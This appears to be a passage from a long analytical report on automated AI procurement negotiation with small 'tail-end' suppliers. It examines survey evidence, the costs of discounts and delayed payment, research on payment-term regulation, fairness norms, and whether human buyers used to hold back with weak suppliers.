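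The 37% of suppliers who never start a negotiation probably didn't answer the survey, because they hadn't used the chatbot and couldn't really compare it with anything. In a hypothetical case, a retailer contacts 1,000 suppliers, of which 630 start a negotiation, 500 sign, and 200 of the signers fill in a questionnaire. If 82% of those 200 prefer the software, that is 164 firms, or 16% of those contacted. The survey would give no evidence about whether the other 800 firms like it as much.

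It's also unclear which human the suppliers had in mind. According to the June interview, buyers don't negotiate with the vast majority of suppliers, and some of Veritiv's suppliers had not heard from its procurement team in years. Such a supplier might compare the chatbot with another customer's buyer, an unanswered email, or a buyer it had only imagined. Some vendors may well have felt more "heard" by the bot than they ever had by the company, as Rand told Kahn, but the company had given them little attention before.

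Automated negotiation is convenient for suppliers, who can answer at any hour and in their own language. ASCM reports that they feel better informed and less rushed because they can consider an offer at their own pace. For suppliers who used to get no attention, the interview in Procurement Magazine (2026) calls structured engagement "unambiguously better". That is probably true for a firm that had been trying for years to get someone to discuss early payment, but a firm that was content with its price might have preferred to be left alone.

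Only the 80% figure covers the outcome as well as the experience, and it combines the two, so we can't tell how many suppliers thought the terms fair but would have preferred to deal with a person. Pactum denies that AI negotiation means worse terms for suppliers, arguing that every supplier goes through the same process and faces the same criteria. That would prevent favouritism but not bad terms, since a buyer could demand the same 5% discount from everyone.

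### Why a supplier might say yes

Agreement rates look like firmer evidence than surveys because a supplier who signs has money at stake, but they may not show that suppliers prefer the new contract to the old one. If the owner of the cart-repair firm accepts a new contract, she presumably prefers it to what she thinks will happen if she refuses, which may be worse than keeping the old contract.

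Let c be the yearly cost to her of what the agent asks for, and g the yearly value of what she gets in return. Let p be the amount by which she thinks refusing would raise the chance of losing the contract this year, and L what that loss would cost her. If she cares only about money, she accepts when

g + p × L > c

She is better off than under the old contract only when g > c. The two conditions differ by p × L, which measures her worry about refusing.

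Suppose the agent asks for 2% off her $100,000 contract and offers nothing in return, so c is $2,000 and g is zero. She currently makes $20,000 a year on the contract. If she has other customers to turn to, she would still make $5,000 after losing it, so L is $15,000, and she should accept if she thinks refusing adds more than 13 percentage points to the risk of losing the contract. Without other customers, she would lose $15,000 a year, so L is $35,000 and an added risk of just under 6 points is enough. If she puts the added risk at 10 points, she would give up as much as $1,500 a year with nothing in return if she has other customers, and as much as $3,500 if she doesn't.

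The more a supplier depends on the buyer, then, the less its acceptance shows about whether the deal is good for it. This is true even if the retailer has threatened no one and has no intention of dropping a firm that says no, because p is the owner's guess, and an unexpected email from her biggest customer gives her a reason to worry.

On the other hand, g can be large. If the agent promised $15,000 of extra work a year at the same 20% margin, she would earn $3,000 from it and come out ahead even after the discount. A longer notice period is worth less. If the retailer can currently leave at once, 60 days' notice would save the dependent firm about $5,800 if the retailer left. At a one-in-ten chance of that each year, the notice is worth about $580 a year, which doesn't cover a $2,000 discount. A contract fixed for three years would be worth more, especially if it helped her get a bank loan.

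Her fear of refusing might also be justified. If a rival has offered to do the work for $95,000 and the retailer is ready to switch, a 2% discount that keeps the contract is a good deal for her, even though she earns less than last year. Whether she has benefited depends on what we compare the deal with. Robert Nozick faced the same difficulty in his essay *Coercion* (1969), which counts a proposal as a threat if it would leave someone worse off than the normal and expected course of events, and as an offer if it would leave them better off. If the owner could expect her contract to continue at $100,000, a hint that the retailer may look elsewhere unless she takes 2% off is a threat. If the retailer was going to invite bids anyway, the same hint is an offer, because it gives her a way to avoid them.

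After five quiet years, both descriptions are plausible. The owner has hired people expecting the work to continue. The retailer never promised that it would, and her price would have faced ordinary competition sooner if anyone had had time to review it.

In Walmart's own results, about a third of the suppliers it approached didn't reach an agreement. This is some evidence against widespread fear, because more would presumably have signed if most suppliers had thought they would lose Walmart's business by refusing. But this third includes firms that never opened the email, and the firms that did refuse may have been those with plenty of other customers.

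A busy owner may also accept terms that give up $420 because arguing about them would take an afternoon. Pactum reports that one in four agreements is signed within a day of the first email, and that its fastest negotiation took 87 seconds from first contact to agreement. That supplier may have known exactly what it wanted, but it had little time to calculate what the deal was worth.

### Offers from a machine

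Suppliers may also respond differently to a machine than to a person. *AI and Procurement* (Cui, Li and Zhang, 2022) reports a field experiment with a trading company on an online wholesale platform. The researchers asked suppliers for price quotes under three identities: a woman, a man and a chatbot. In some requests, the buyer also signalled that it was using a smart AI system to recommend which supplier to choose.

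Without that signal, suppliers quoted the chatbot higher prices than they quoted the human buyers. With it, the chatbot received lower quotes, and the buyer gained most from AI when it combined the chatbot with smart selection. In Goizueta Business School's article *Do Wholesalers Discriminate Against AI in Procurement Practices?*, Cui suggests that suppliers assume a machine that merely asks for prices is ignorant of the market and unable to make decisions, and see no relationship worth building with it. Suppliers in 2026 are less likely to assume that a chatbot is stupid, so the price gap may have shrunk.

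This result complicates the survey findings, since suppliers may say they like a chatbot and still charge it more when they are free to name a price. But the wholesalers were quoting to a new customer, while in a campaign the agent usually reopens an existing contract and asks for a concession. The tail-end supplier then mostly decides whether to accept.

Economists study that sort of decision with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would therefore accept any offer above zero, but many people refuse low offers.

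In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003) had 19 people respond to proposed splits of $10 while lying in a brain scanner. The participants believed some offers came from people they had just met and others from a computer. They accepted nearly all the even splits, but refused offers of $1 or $2 more often when they thought a person had made them. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with negative emotions such as disgust. In *Affective state and decision-making in the Ultimatum Game*, Van 't Wout, Kahn and colleagues (2006) found that skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, was higher for unfair offers from people, but not for unfair offers from computers.

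If this carries over to procurement, an agent could get suppliers to accept a smaller share of the surplus than a human buyer could, even when the suppliers don't depend on the buyer. Refusing is the main way a small firm can punish an unfair offer, and these experiments suggest that people are less inclined to punish a machine.

However, the computer in those games wasn't acting for a company, whereas the cart firm's owner knows that the retailer will keep the discount. In an earlier experiment, reported in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995), Sally Blount told some participants that the other player had chosen the split and others that chance had. The other player kept the rest of the money in both cases, yet people would accept less when chance had decided. They seem to have objected both to the low amount and to someone choosing to treat them badly.

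In a campaign, someone at the retailer chose the agent's targets and limits. An owner who sees this may react as she would to a human buyer. She may even be angrier, since some contractors could take offence at being left to negotiate with a chatbot, as Kahn noted in 2021. If she instead attributes the request to "the system", she may accept a discount she would have argued about with a person.

### What data would tell fear from benefit

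A retailer and its software vendor already hold some of the data needed to distinguish between these explanations. Pactum records every offer and counteroffer, and its dashboards list the suppliers who declined. Combined with the retailer's order records, this data would show whether suppliers who agreed to a discount in return for more business got it in the following year, and what happened to those who refused. If the retailer renewed the contracts of those who refused as often as those of similar suppliers it never contacted, the fear of refusing was mistaken, although it may still have led others to agree.

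The retailer could learn how much each supplier depends on it by asking what share of the supplier's sales it accounts for, preferably through an independent researcher who kept the answers from the purchasing team. If dependent suppliers agreed to the same request more often than others, this alone wouldn't prove that they were afraid, because they might value the offer of extra work more.

An experiment could separate the two. The retailer would add a sentence to a random half of the invitations, promising that a supplier who declines will keep its present contract and that declining won't affect future orders. The retailer would have to honor this promise. Everything else about the offer would stay the same, so any fall in acceptance would come mainly from suppliers who would otherwise have accepted because they feared the consequences of refusing.

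For example, suppose 80% of dependent suppliers accept without the promise and 50% with it, while acceptance among other suppliers falls only from 60% to 55%. Fear would then account for about 30 percentage points of acceptance among dependent suppliers and 5 among the rest. If acceptance hardly changed in either group, the buyers' case would be much stronger. The test would cost little to run, since Pactum already compares results across different wordings and invitation days.

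## What do a lower price and later payment cost a small supplier?

The owner of a small firm can read the cost of a discount off the offer. Later payment is harder to price, because she still gets the full sum in the end. What she loses is the interest on money she has to borrow while she waits:

yearly cost = yearly sales × (extra days ÷ 365) × cost of borrowing

Suppose a printing firm sells a retailer $200,000 of shelf labels and price signs a year and keeps 8%, or $16,000, as profit. The retailer's negotiating agent asks for a 3% discount and 60 days to pay instead of 30.

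The discount cuts the firm's profit by $6,000, or three eighths, because paper, ink and wages cost as much as before. The extra 30 days mean that the retailer always owes the firm about $16,400 more than it used to. If the firm borrows that at 15%, it pays about $2,470 a year in interest. Together, the two concessions cut its profit to about $7,530. With a margin of 4% instead of 8%, it would be making a small loss.

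The owner may worry less about the interest than about the $16,400 itself, which is slightly more than she earns from the contract in a year. When the new terms start, the retailer pays her nothing for a month, but she still has to pay her staff on time. Over 90% of small American businesses pay their employees at least twice a month, according to a survey cited in *Can Paying Firms More Quickly Affect Aggregate Employment?* (Barrot and Nanda, 2017). If no bank will lend her the money, she has to turn down work or pay her own suppliers late, and the formula understates her loss.

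### What small firms pay to borrow

The 15% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. *Small Business Economic Trends* (Dunkelberg and Wade, 2026), which surveys members of the National Federation of Independent Business, reports that American small business owners paid an average of 8.5% on short-term loans in October 2026. Only 759 of the 10,000 owners in the sample gave usable answers. The average leaves out firms that couldn't get a loan at all, for which waiting is most expensive. At the high end, Barrot and Nanda inferred a cost of about 40% for small government contractors in the years after the 2008 financial crisis.

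| Cost of borrowing | Yearly cost of 30 extra days | Share of the firm's $16,000 profit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $820 | 5% |
| 8.5% | $1,400 | 9% |
| 15% | $2,470 | 15% |
| 40% | $6,580 | 41% |

For a firm with ordinary bank credit, the discount costs far more than the delay. The delay costs more only when a firm borrows at a rate above about 36.5%.

The 8% margin is also an assumption, because Dunkelberg and Wade track whether profits are rising or falling, not how large they are. In October, the share of owners reporting lower profits exceeded the share reporting higher profits by 23 percentage points, so many small firms have less room for a discount than they had a few months ago.

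The number of days in the formula is the time until the money arrives, even if the contract sets an earlier date. If the retailer pays its 60-day invoices on day 70, the printing firm loses another $820 a year at 15%. A 45-day deadline that the retailer always meets is therefore better for the firm than a 30-day deadline that it usually misses by three weeks.

### The retailer gains less than the supplier loses

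A discount only moves money from the supplier to the buyer, but later payment can leave them worse off in total. A retailer that borrows at 5% gains only about $820 a year from holding the $16,400, while the printing firm loses $2,470, for a combined loss of about $1,640 a year. The retailer would do better to leave payment at 30 days and ask for 0.5% off the price, which would bring it $1,000 and cost the firm about $1,470 less than the delay.

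Pactum advertises longer payment terms by saying that 10 more days on $1 billion of spending frees about $27 million. The arithmetic is right, but that cash comes from the suppliers, and the buyer still has to pay it eventually. At 5% interest, holding it is worth about $1.4 million a year to the buyer. Going without it would cost the suppliers $2.3 million a year if they all borrowed at 8.5%, and $4.1 million if they borrowed at 15%. In practice, much of any $1 billion goes to large suppliers that may borrow as cheaply as the buyer does, so most of the net loss comes from paying small suppliers later. But a small supplier with idle cash earning 4% would lose less from waiting than the buyer would gain.

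*Small lending big* (Murfin and Njoroge, 2012) makes the same point with the example of Walmart and a firm that sells it candied fruit for fruitcakes. Walmart borrows at 5% and the supplier at 10%. If Walmart pays $1 at once for fruit that it will sell for $2, it earns 95 cents after interest. If it pays later, the supplier has to charge $1.10 to cover its own interest, and Walmart earns 90 cents. A buyer strong enough to dictate terms should therefore pay promptly and use its strength to get a lower price.

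Large retailers don't all do this. Murfin and Njoroge suggest that buyers delay payment until they have had time to check the quality of the goods. They found that manufacturers with more warranty claims than others in their industry waited longer to be paid. Firms that had recently begun selling to Walmart, Target or JCPenney were paid roughly a day sooner for each year the relationship lasted. Checking quality is a sensible reason to delay paying a new maker of electric kettles, but a weak reason to delay paying a printing firm that has been a supplier for five years and whose misprints show up within days.

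A buyer running an automated campaign may also ask for later payment simply because its value function leaves out the supplier's costs, as the supermarket chain's did.

### Early payment and supply-chain finance

Longer terms are wasteful because the supplier pays more to borrow than the retailer does, and earlier payment is valuable for the same reason. If the retailer paid the printing firm on day 10 instead of day 30, it would lose about $550 a year in interest, and the firm would save $1,640. Any discount for early payment between roughly 0.3% and 0.8% would leave both better off.

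Supply-chain finance is meant to achieve this without using the retailer's cash. The retailer approves an invoice, and a bank or finance company pays the supplier early, minus a charge. The retailer then pays the financier on the original due date. Because the financier relies on the retailer to pay, it can charge a rate close to the retailer's own borrowing rate. Small firms can also sell their invoices to a factoring company without the retailer's help, but Barrot and Nanda note that they tend to do so only as a last resort, since customers may take it as a sign that the firm is failing. A programme that the retailer runs shouldn't carry that stigma.

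The supplier's gain or loss depends on what happens to the due date. Suppose the printing firm receives the offer in Pactum's illustration, a choice between payment on day 120 and payment on day 10, and the programme charges 6% a year. The table compares this offer with some alternatives, all measured against payment on day 30.

| Arrangement | Firm | Retailer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer pays on day 60 | −$2,466 | +$822 | −$1,644 |
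| Retailer pays on day 10 for a 0.5% discount | +$644 | +$452 | +$1,096 |
| Due on day 30, programme pays on day 10 | +$986 | $0 | +$986 |
| Due on day 60, programme pays on day 10 | $0 | +$822 | +$822 |
| Due on day 120, programme pays on day 10 | −$1,973 | +$2,466 | +$493 |

With a 60-day due date, the programme exactly offsets what the longer terms cost the firm, and the retailer gets its extra month. With a 120-day due date, the two sides together still gain a little, but the firm loses money because it pays 110 days' interest to be paid 20 days sooner than before. The firm would break even only if the programme charged about 2.7% or less, well below what the retailer pays to borrow.

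The owner would still choose payment on day 10 over waiting 120 days with no programme, because that wait would cost her about $7,400 more a year than the old terms did.

She would also come to depend on the programme. If the financier withdrew, she would have to find another $60,000 to carry the same invoices. Murfin and Njoroge studied a similar case, that of CIT, a big lender to small and medium-sized American manufacturers that ran into trouble from 2007. When a major customer paid slowly, the 43 suppliers in their sample that had borrowed from CIT cut investment more sharply than other suppliers did.

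### What happened when payment times changed

Waiting for payment costs a small supplier more than interest if the delay stops it from hiring or pushes it into bankruptcy. Researchers have tested for these effects mainly by studying government decisions that made customers pay faster.

In September 2011 the Obama administration announced QuickPay, which told federal agencies to pay small contractors within 15 days instead of 30. It sped up about $70 billion of payments a year. Barrot and Nanda compared local industries that did a lot of this contract work with others that did little, from early 2011 to early 2015. For each dollar of yearly sales that the government now paid for sooner, yearly payroll rose by almost 7 cents. About 80% of the rise came from new jobs and the rest from higher earnings. Payroll showed no such effect from contracts with large firms, or from small firms' contracts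 that agencies were already paying within 15 days, so government spending in general is unlikely to explain the result.

The published version, *The Employment Effects of Faster Payment* (Barrot and Nanda, 2020), adds records of individual establishments. For at least three years, employment grew faster at the contractors that benefited. They also began paying their own suppliers sooner. Some of the hiring came at the expense of other employers. Where unemployment was low, total employment didn't rise, because neighbouring firms hired less.

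The contractors were about the right size to compare with the tail, with a median of six employees and $600,000 in yearly sales. If the printing firm responded as they did, being paid 15 days sooner would add about $14,000 a year to its payroll, perhaps enough for a part-time job. But QuickPay began when banks were lending little to small firms, and the effect would probably be smaller when firms can borrow at 8.5%. Slower payment may also destroy fewer jobs than faster payment creates, because a growing firm can use extra cash to hire, while a firm that loses cash may first run down its savings or drop the slow-paying customer.

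A 2006 French law barred road hauliers from giving their customers more than 30 days to pay, and actual payment times fell by 15%. *Trade Credit and Industry Dynamics* (Barrot, 2016) compared hauliers with firms in industries that had similar customers and suppliers but didn't use haulage. Hauliers' chance of filing for bankruptcy fell by 0.6 percentage points, a quarter of its earlier level, and the effect was still there six years later. It was concentrated among firms that were small, young, indebted or short of cash. Their earnings didn't fall, so customers don't seem to have offset the benefit by paying lower prices.

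Hauliers are a fair proxy for many suppliers of services to stores, because retailers buy a lot of transport. However, the law changed the terms of all a haulier's customers at once, whereas a campaign by one retailer changes only that retailer's terms. The French result is therefore a serious warning for a supplier that depends on the retailer, but weak evidence about a firm with many other customers.

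Murfin and Njoroge matched 41 large retailers, including Walmart, Target and Costco, with 702 of their suppliers. A retailer may pay a struggling supplier differently from a thriving one, so they used each retailer's average payment time across all its suppliers, which no small vendor could influence. When a retailer took about 16 days longer to pay, a supplier's yearly capital spending fell by 0.79% of its assets, a large drop given that the average supplier spent about 5%. Suppliers with a credit rating borrowed to cover the gap and didn't cut investment. The published version, *The Implicit Costs of Trade Credit Borrowing by Large Firms* (2015), reports the sharpest effects when bank credit was tight.

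The buyers studied were the kind considered here, but the suppliers were much larger, with median sales of $147 million. A printing firm has no credit rating and less access to finance than most of those suppliers, so slow payment would presumably constrain it more, although it may have few investments to postpone.

### When faster payment costs the supplier

Faster payment worked out worse for suppliers in Chile. In December 2006 a large retailer agreed with the government to pay its small suppliers within 30 days instead of 90. The agreement covered more than 1,000 firms with yearly sales below about $4 million. *Financial Contracting and Organizational Form* (Breza and Liberman, 2017) compared the same products sold by firms somewhat below and somewhat above that limit. The retailer became 11% less likely to buy a product from a firm the agreement was meant to protect. It used its own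 subsidiaries more instead, and bought less overall of the products that had mostly come from protected firms.

The suppliers that kept their sales also received lower prices for their goods. In the World Bank's *Trade Credit and Organizational Form*, Liberman describes an earlier draft of the study, in which prices fell by an average of 4.6% in return for payment 60 days sooner. For a supplier borrowing at 15% interest, being paid 60 days sooner is worth about 2.5% of the price. A supplier would have gained from the exchange only if it was borrowing at more than about 28%. The retailer could borrow from banks at 7% to 11%.

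The Chilean agreement covered only small suppliers, so the retailer could turn to larger ones that still offered 90 days, whereas French customers couldn't get longer credit from any haulier. This difference can't be the whole explanation. France later limited payment terms across the economy, and Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trade Credit and Supply Chain Relationships*, found that this made buyers and suppliers more likely to stop trading with each other, particularly when the supplier had low margins. The limit also led to new relationships further down the supply chain.

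For a supplier facing a campaign, this is the best evidence in favour of accepting longer terms. A printing firm that insists on 30 days while its rivals accept 60 is in a similar position to the small Chilean suppliers, and it may lose orders even if the retailer has nothing against it. Liberman reports that the effect was weaker for older firms and for goods whose quality is easy to judge, and both conditions apply to the printing firm.

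### What the supplier would need in return

A small discount can also be a good bargain for the supplier if the retailer gives something in return. Each of the things retailers usually offer is worth accepting if the discount is small enough.

At ordinary interest rates, faster payment saves a supplier less than a 3% discount costs it. If the retailer paid the printing firm on the day of delivery, the firm would save 30 days of interest, or 1.2% of the price at a 15% annual rate. A firm that could borrow only at 40% would save 3.3% and would gain from the deal.

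More work can pay for the discount, depending on what the work costs to do. The growth in orders that the firm needs to keep its old profit is:

growth needed = discount ÷ (margin on extra work − discount)

Margins here are measured at the old price. If extra orders cost as much to fill as existing ones, the margin is 8% and the firm needs 60% more work, or $120,000 a year. If the presses stand idle on Fridays and the rent is already paid, the margin on extra work might be 20%, and the firm needs only about 18% more, or $35,000. A buyer can plausibly offer that much by moving another region's signs to the same firm. If the retailer also takes 60 days to pay, the firm has to find cash to cover the cost of the new orders until then.

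A longer contract helps most when the firm has debts. If a three-year commitment persuades the bank to lend at 8.5% instead of 15%, the firm saves $65 a year on every $1,000 it owes, so the $6,000 discount pays for itself only if the firm owes more than about $92,000. An owner who has just bought a press might well owe that much. But the commitment has to bind the retailer. American government contracts usually let the agency cancel at any time, and Barrot and Nanda give this as one reason contractors had trouble borrowing against them, even with the US government as the customer.

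## Did human buyers hold back with weak suppliers?

A purchasing manager who had seen the printing firm's accounts would have known that a 3% discount takes three eighths of its profit. She might have decided not to ask for it, or she might have asked for 5%. Automation removes a protection only if buyers like her used to hold back, and how much it removes depends on why they did.

A strong buyer might leave a weak supplier alone because pressing harder seems unfair. Or it might expect pressing to backfire because the supplier could go bankrupt, other suppliers could hear about it, or the buyer may need a favour later. Its staff may instead lack the time to negotiate. The supplier can't tell these reasons apart because it hears nothing in each case, but they lead to different results once bargaining takes little staff time.

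| Why the buyer holds back | Which suppliers this protects | What happens when bargaining becomes cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Existing suppliers, especially those that can't leave | The buyer may propose swaps, but still doesn't exploit their weakness |
| Self-interest | Those that are hard to replace, or whose complaints would do damage | The buyer still spares these and presses the rest |
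| Lack of time | Any supplier with a small contract | The buyer approaches all of them |

A buyer's self-interest may do little to protect a small supplier. The cart-repair firm with no other customers would accept $70,000 a year for work that now earns it $100,000, though it would lose $10,000 a year at that price. If it closed after a year, the retailer would have saved $30,000 but would then have to pay a rival $105,000 a year, $5,000 more than it used to pay. The extra cost would take six years to use up the saving. Only a buyer who expected real trouble in the meantime, such as stores full of broken carts, would have a selfish reason to keep the firm in business.

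### Decency among Wisconsin manufacturers

The best-known evidence that businesses treat each other decently is *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963), a law professor's study of how much businesses used contract law. It drew on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin, and most were manufacturers. The interviews lasted from 30 minutes to six hours.

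These companies relied on contracts much less than their lawyers would have liked. A packaging manufacturer checked samples of its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that in 60% to 75% of them it had failed to agree on terms with the customer or to form a contract. When something went wrong, buyers and sellers usually sorted it out by telephone without mentioning the contract. One purchasing agent said that nobody who wants to stay in business runs to lawyers, because "one must behave decently".

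His explanation mixes decency with self-interest, as do most of the reasons Macaulay gives. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for five to 25 years, in a relationship that included dinners and Christmas gifts. Sellers had rationed goods among their customers after the Second World War, so buyers wanted to have their suppliers' goodwill before the next shortage. Unusually demanding buyers became known to suppliers, who gave them only what they were forced to give. A buyer also had to be careful with a supplier that was one of its own big customers.

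Hardly any of this would have helped the cart firm. It has no salesman who takes the retailer's buyer to dinner, the retailer isn't worried about a national shortage of cart repairs, and the firm buys almost nothing from the retailer.

The restraint that Macaulay documents best also came from sellers, not buyers. By law, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller its expenses so far plus its lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents he asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses, such as scrapped steel. All 17 sales staff he asked said they often had to accept cancellations. The sellers were giving up money they were legally owed, presumably to keep the customer.

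Strong buyers could also insist on their own terms, and the big car companies and paper manufacturers made suppliers accept their printed ones. A purchasing agent at one of the largest American manufacturers had suppliers sign a form agreeing to its conditions and threw away any conflicting form they enclosed. Firms that supplied General Motors mostly did business as General Motors wanted. Macaulay adds that even a very large buyer may depend on a small supplier for a while once production of an essential part has begun. In a comment printed after the article, the sociologist William Evan objected that Macaulay had still given too little weight to bargaining power.

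Economists and management scholars treat Macaulay's article as the foundation of research on relational contracting, according to Klein (2013) in *ContractsProf Blog Symposium on Stuart Macaulay*. Relational contracts are agreements that hold because both sides want to keep dealing with each other. Klein quotes the economist Oliver Williamson, who took from Macaulay that firms settle disputes privately more often than in court. The stronger firm may still get its way in these private settlements.

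### What the public considers unfair

Better evidence for a norm against exploiting weakness comes from telephone surveys in Toronto and Vancouver in 1984 and 1985. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) told randomly chosen residents about a firm's decision and asked whether it was acceptable or unfair. The table pairs some of their cases with similar supplier situations, which the surveys didn't cover.

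| What respondents heard | Called it unfair | A similar case for a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| A landlord learns that a tenant is unlikely to move and adds $40 a month to the planned rent | 91% | A retailer asks for a discount because the supplier has no other customers |
| A profitable company cuts wages by 5% because it could easily replace its workers | 77% | A profitable retailer asks for a discount because rivals would do the work for less |
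| The company makes the same cut while losing money | 32% | A retailer in financial trouble asks for the same discount |
| A shop pays a new employee $7 an hour after one on $9 leaves | 27% | A retailer pays its next supplier less than the last one |
| A grocer passes on a 30-cent rise in the wholesale price of lettuce | 21% | A supplier charges more because steel has gone up |

Kahneman and colleagues explain the pattern with a principle they call dual entitlement. The people who deal with a firm are entitled to the terms they are used to (the "reference transaction"), and the firm is entitled to its usual profit. It may therefore impose worse terms to protect that profit, but not to increase it. The firm may protect its profit even when doing so causes hardship. For example, 75% of respondents accepted a rent increase that covered the landlord's higher costs, even though it would force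 a tenant on a fixed income to move.

By this standard, a profitable retailer shouldn't ask the cart firm for 2% off just because the owner has nowhere else to go. The price she has received for five years is her reference transaction. The standard also supports her asking for a higher price when her costs rise, which she may never have had a chance to do.

The principle has gaps, though, because respondents objected much less to losing a bonus than to a pay cut of the same size. When a company's growth had stalled, 61% called a 10% wage cut unfair, but only 20% objected to ending a 10% annual bonus. Similarly, if a retailer's contract allows 60 days to pay but it has always paid the printing firm on day 30, it could probably start taking the full 60 days without seeming very unfair. The delay would cost the firm $2,470 a year at 15% interest, the same as changing the contract would.

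People also get used to new terms. Kahneman and colleagues argue that terms that seem unfair at first may later become the reference transaction. If an agent asked for a small discount every spring, the request might eventually seem as normal as the old price did.

The surveys don't show whether such a norm restrains purchasing managers. They asked members of the public, who are more often tenants and employees than landlords and employers, and the respondents didn't expect everyone to behave fairly. In one case, a gardener whose business was doing well learned that he could hire equally good workers for $6 an hour instead of $7. Only 25% of respondents thought it fair for him to replace his workers or bargain their pay down, but 49% guessed that he would try to cut his labour costs. In another, a car mechanic could make extra money by replacing an expensive part that he could have repaired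 cheaply. On average, respondents expected about 3.6 mechanics in ten to save a regular customer the money, and 3.7 to do so for a tourist who would never return. They evidently believed that a minority of people are honest even when dishonesty would have no consequences. These were guesses about mechanics, but a purchasing manager alone with a weak supplier is in a similar position.

Other firms comply because somebody can punish them. In the surveys, 68% of respondents said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the closer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. Kahneman and colleagues also ran an experiment in which students could split $12 evenly with a stranger who had treated someone else unfairly, or split $10 evenly with one who had been fair. About three quarters chose the $10, giving up a dollar of their own. A dependent supplier can't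 punish an unfair buyer this way without losing the customer that keeps it in business.

Fear of bad publicity can also restrain a firm. During a petrol shortage on the American West Coast in 1920, Standard Oil of California rationed fuel instead of raising prices, although no law stopped it from raising them. Its confidential documents show that its officers worried about their public image. This fear is less likely to restrain a retailer buying cart repairs, because hardly anyone knows what it pays for them, whereas drivers notice the price of petrol.

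The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) credited Richard Thaler, that year's Nobel laureate in economics, with showing that concerns about fairness affect behaviour in consumer and labour markets. A retailer's dealings with its suppliers fall outside both, and a buyer may feel less sympathy for a company than for a tenant, even if the company is only two people.

### Trust from suppliers who need the customer

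Chen, Lewis and Liyanage, in *Buyer fairness and supplier trust*, surveyed 374 people in the United Kingdom who dealt with business customers. Each chose one customer and rated how fairly it shared the gains, how fairly it made decisions, and how much it cared about the supplier's interests. The researchers treated the last rating as a measure of trust. They also measured the supplier's dependence on the customer, mainly by how hard the customer would be to replace.

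Suppliers trusted fair customers more, and a fair process mattered more than a fair share. A customer who scored one point higher on fair process, on a five-point scale, scored about half a point higher on trust. A one-point difference on fair share went with a difference of about a fifth of a point in trust.

Among suppliers with good alternatives, receiving a fair share was associated with more trust only if the process was also fair, while among dependent suppliers either was enough. This difference explained only about 1% of the variation in trust, and the sample was too small to reliably detect an effect that small. Because the survey was taken at one time, it also can't show whether fair treatment produced the trust or trusting suppliers judged the same treatment more favorably.

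Dependent suppliers trusted their customers slightly more, even after accounting for how fair they thought the customers were. Chen and colleagues suggest that these suppliers want to believe in a customer they can't replace. They may overlook late payments, or see a demand for a lower price as a step towards a better relationship. A dependent supplier's good opinion of a buyer is therefore weak evidence that the buyer held back. This is also a reason to be cautious about the surveys in which small suppliers praise negotiating software.

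### Tesco's buyers

Tesco's treatment of its suppliers shows how hard human buyers can press. In September 2014 the British supermarket chain admitted that it had overstated its expected half-year profit by an estimated £250 million. Christine Tacon, the Groceries Code Adjudicator, who enforced Britain's code of conduct for large grocers, then investigated how Tesco had treated suppliers between June 2013 and February 2015. Her report, *Investigation into Tesco plc* (2016), draws on internal emails, which are rare evidence of what buyers say among themselves.

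Tesco paid ordinary, undisputed invoices on time, and several suppliers called it a good payer. Delays arose when the two sides disagreed about an amount or Tesco had made a mistake. Tesco owed one supplier several million pounds because it had applied price changes incorrectly, and repaid it more than two years after the error began. Tacon found that Tesco had also knowingly delayed payments to improve its results. An internal list of ways to reach a half-year target included "Not paying back money owed".

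Some buyers treated a supplier's weakness as an opportunity. One supplier was worried about how much Tesco owed it relative to the size of its business. A Tesco employee wrote internally of "tactically making this difficult for them" to get the supplier to admit in writing that it had underpaid, and eventually to get more money from it. Buyers often used debts as leverage when negotiating the next year's business. Some suppliers gave up money they believed Tesco owed them rather than damage the relationship.

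Most of the suppliers Tacon heard from said Tesco accounted for more than a quarter of their business. She found no correlation between a supplier's size and the delays it suffered, so Tesco doesn't seem to have spared small firms or singled them out. Makers of Tesco's own-brand goods had fewer and less serious delays. This may be because they rarely paid for promotions, which many of the disputes were about, rather than because Tesco was considerate towards firms that had built their business around one customer.

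Even Tesco's written instructions didn't reliably produce restraint. In a November 2014 training presentation, Tesco told buyers to repay suppliers without delay even if they were behind on their targets, but emails from the same period encouraged staff to get suppliers to accept later payment. Dave Lewis, chief executive since 2014, apologised and blamed an "absolute focus on operating margin", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tesco apologises & says it has changed practices* (2016). Most suppliers who spoke to Tacon said that relations had improved by the time she finished.

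Personal ties didn't last long at Tesco either. Suppliers complained that its buyers changed often and that new ones were reluctant to deal with problems they had inherited. The Wisconsin salesmen could build goodwill with the same purchasing agent over decades, but these suppliers felt they had to start again with each new buyer.

Tacon didn't choose suppliers at random, and some came to her attention because an earlier review had found problems, so we can't infer from her findings what share of buyers behave this way. The findings also concern groceries, and the sums involved were far larger than in most tail-end contracts. But they do show that a human buyer who knows a supplier is in difficulty can't be relied on to go easy on it.

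### When a cost works like a rule

Lack of time can be a very effective protection while it lasts. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, makes this argument about privacy. No law needs to forbid strangers across the street from looking into a closed bag, because they can't. For a long time, people were also fairly anonymous in public because collecting and comparing scattered records about them took too much work.

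Surden calls such obstacles latent structural constraints. Nobody designed them as protection, but they make an activity too difficult to carry out on a large scale. He starts from a standard legal definition, in which a person has a right against others if those others have a duty not to do something to that person. A large enough obstacle can stop them just as a legal duty would, so the person has something close to a right that no statute mentions. If a new technology removes the obstacle, the protection goes too, without any legislature voting to end it. Surden suggests that lawmakers look for such cases before the technology spreads, and ask whether they would have wanted a rule if the obstacle had never existed.

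The cost of negotiating with tail-end suppliers was the buyer's time. Because renegotiating the cart firm's contract would have used up a year's savings, the retailer behaved as if it had a rule against reopening contracts worth $100,000 or less. In the same example, software at the lowest price Kahn reported reduced that limit to $36,000. Firms with contracts between the two figures lost their protection because software made negotiating cheaper, not because anyone at the retailer decided they could afford a discount.

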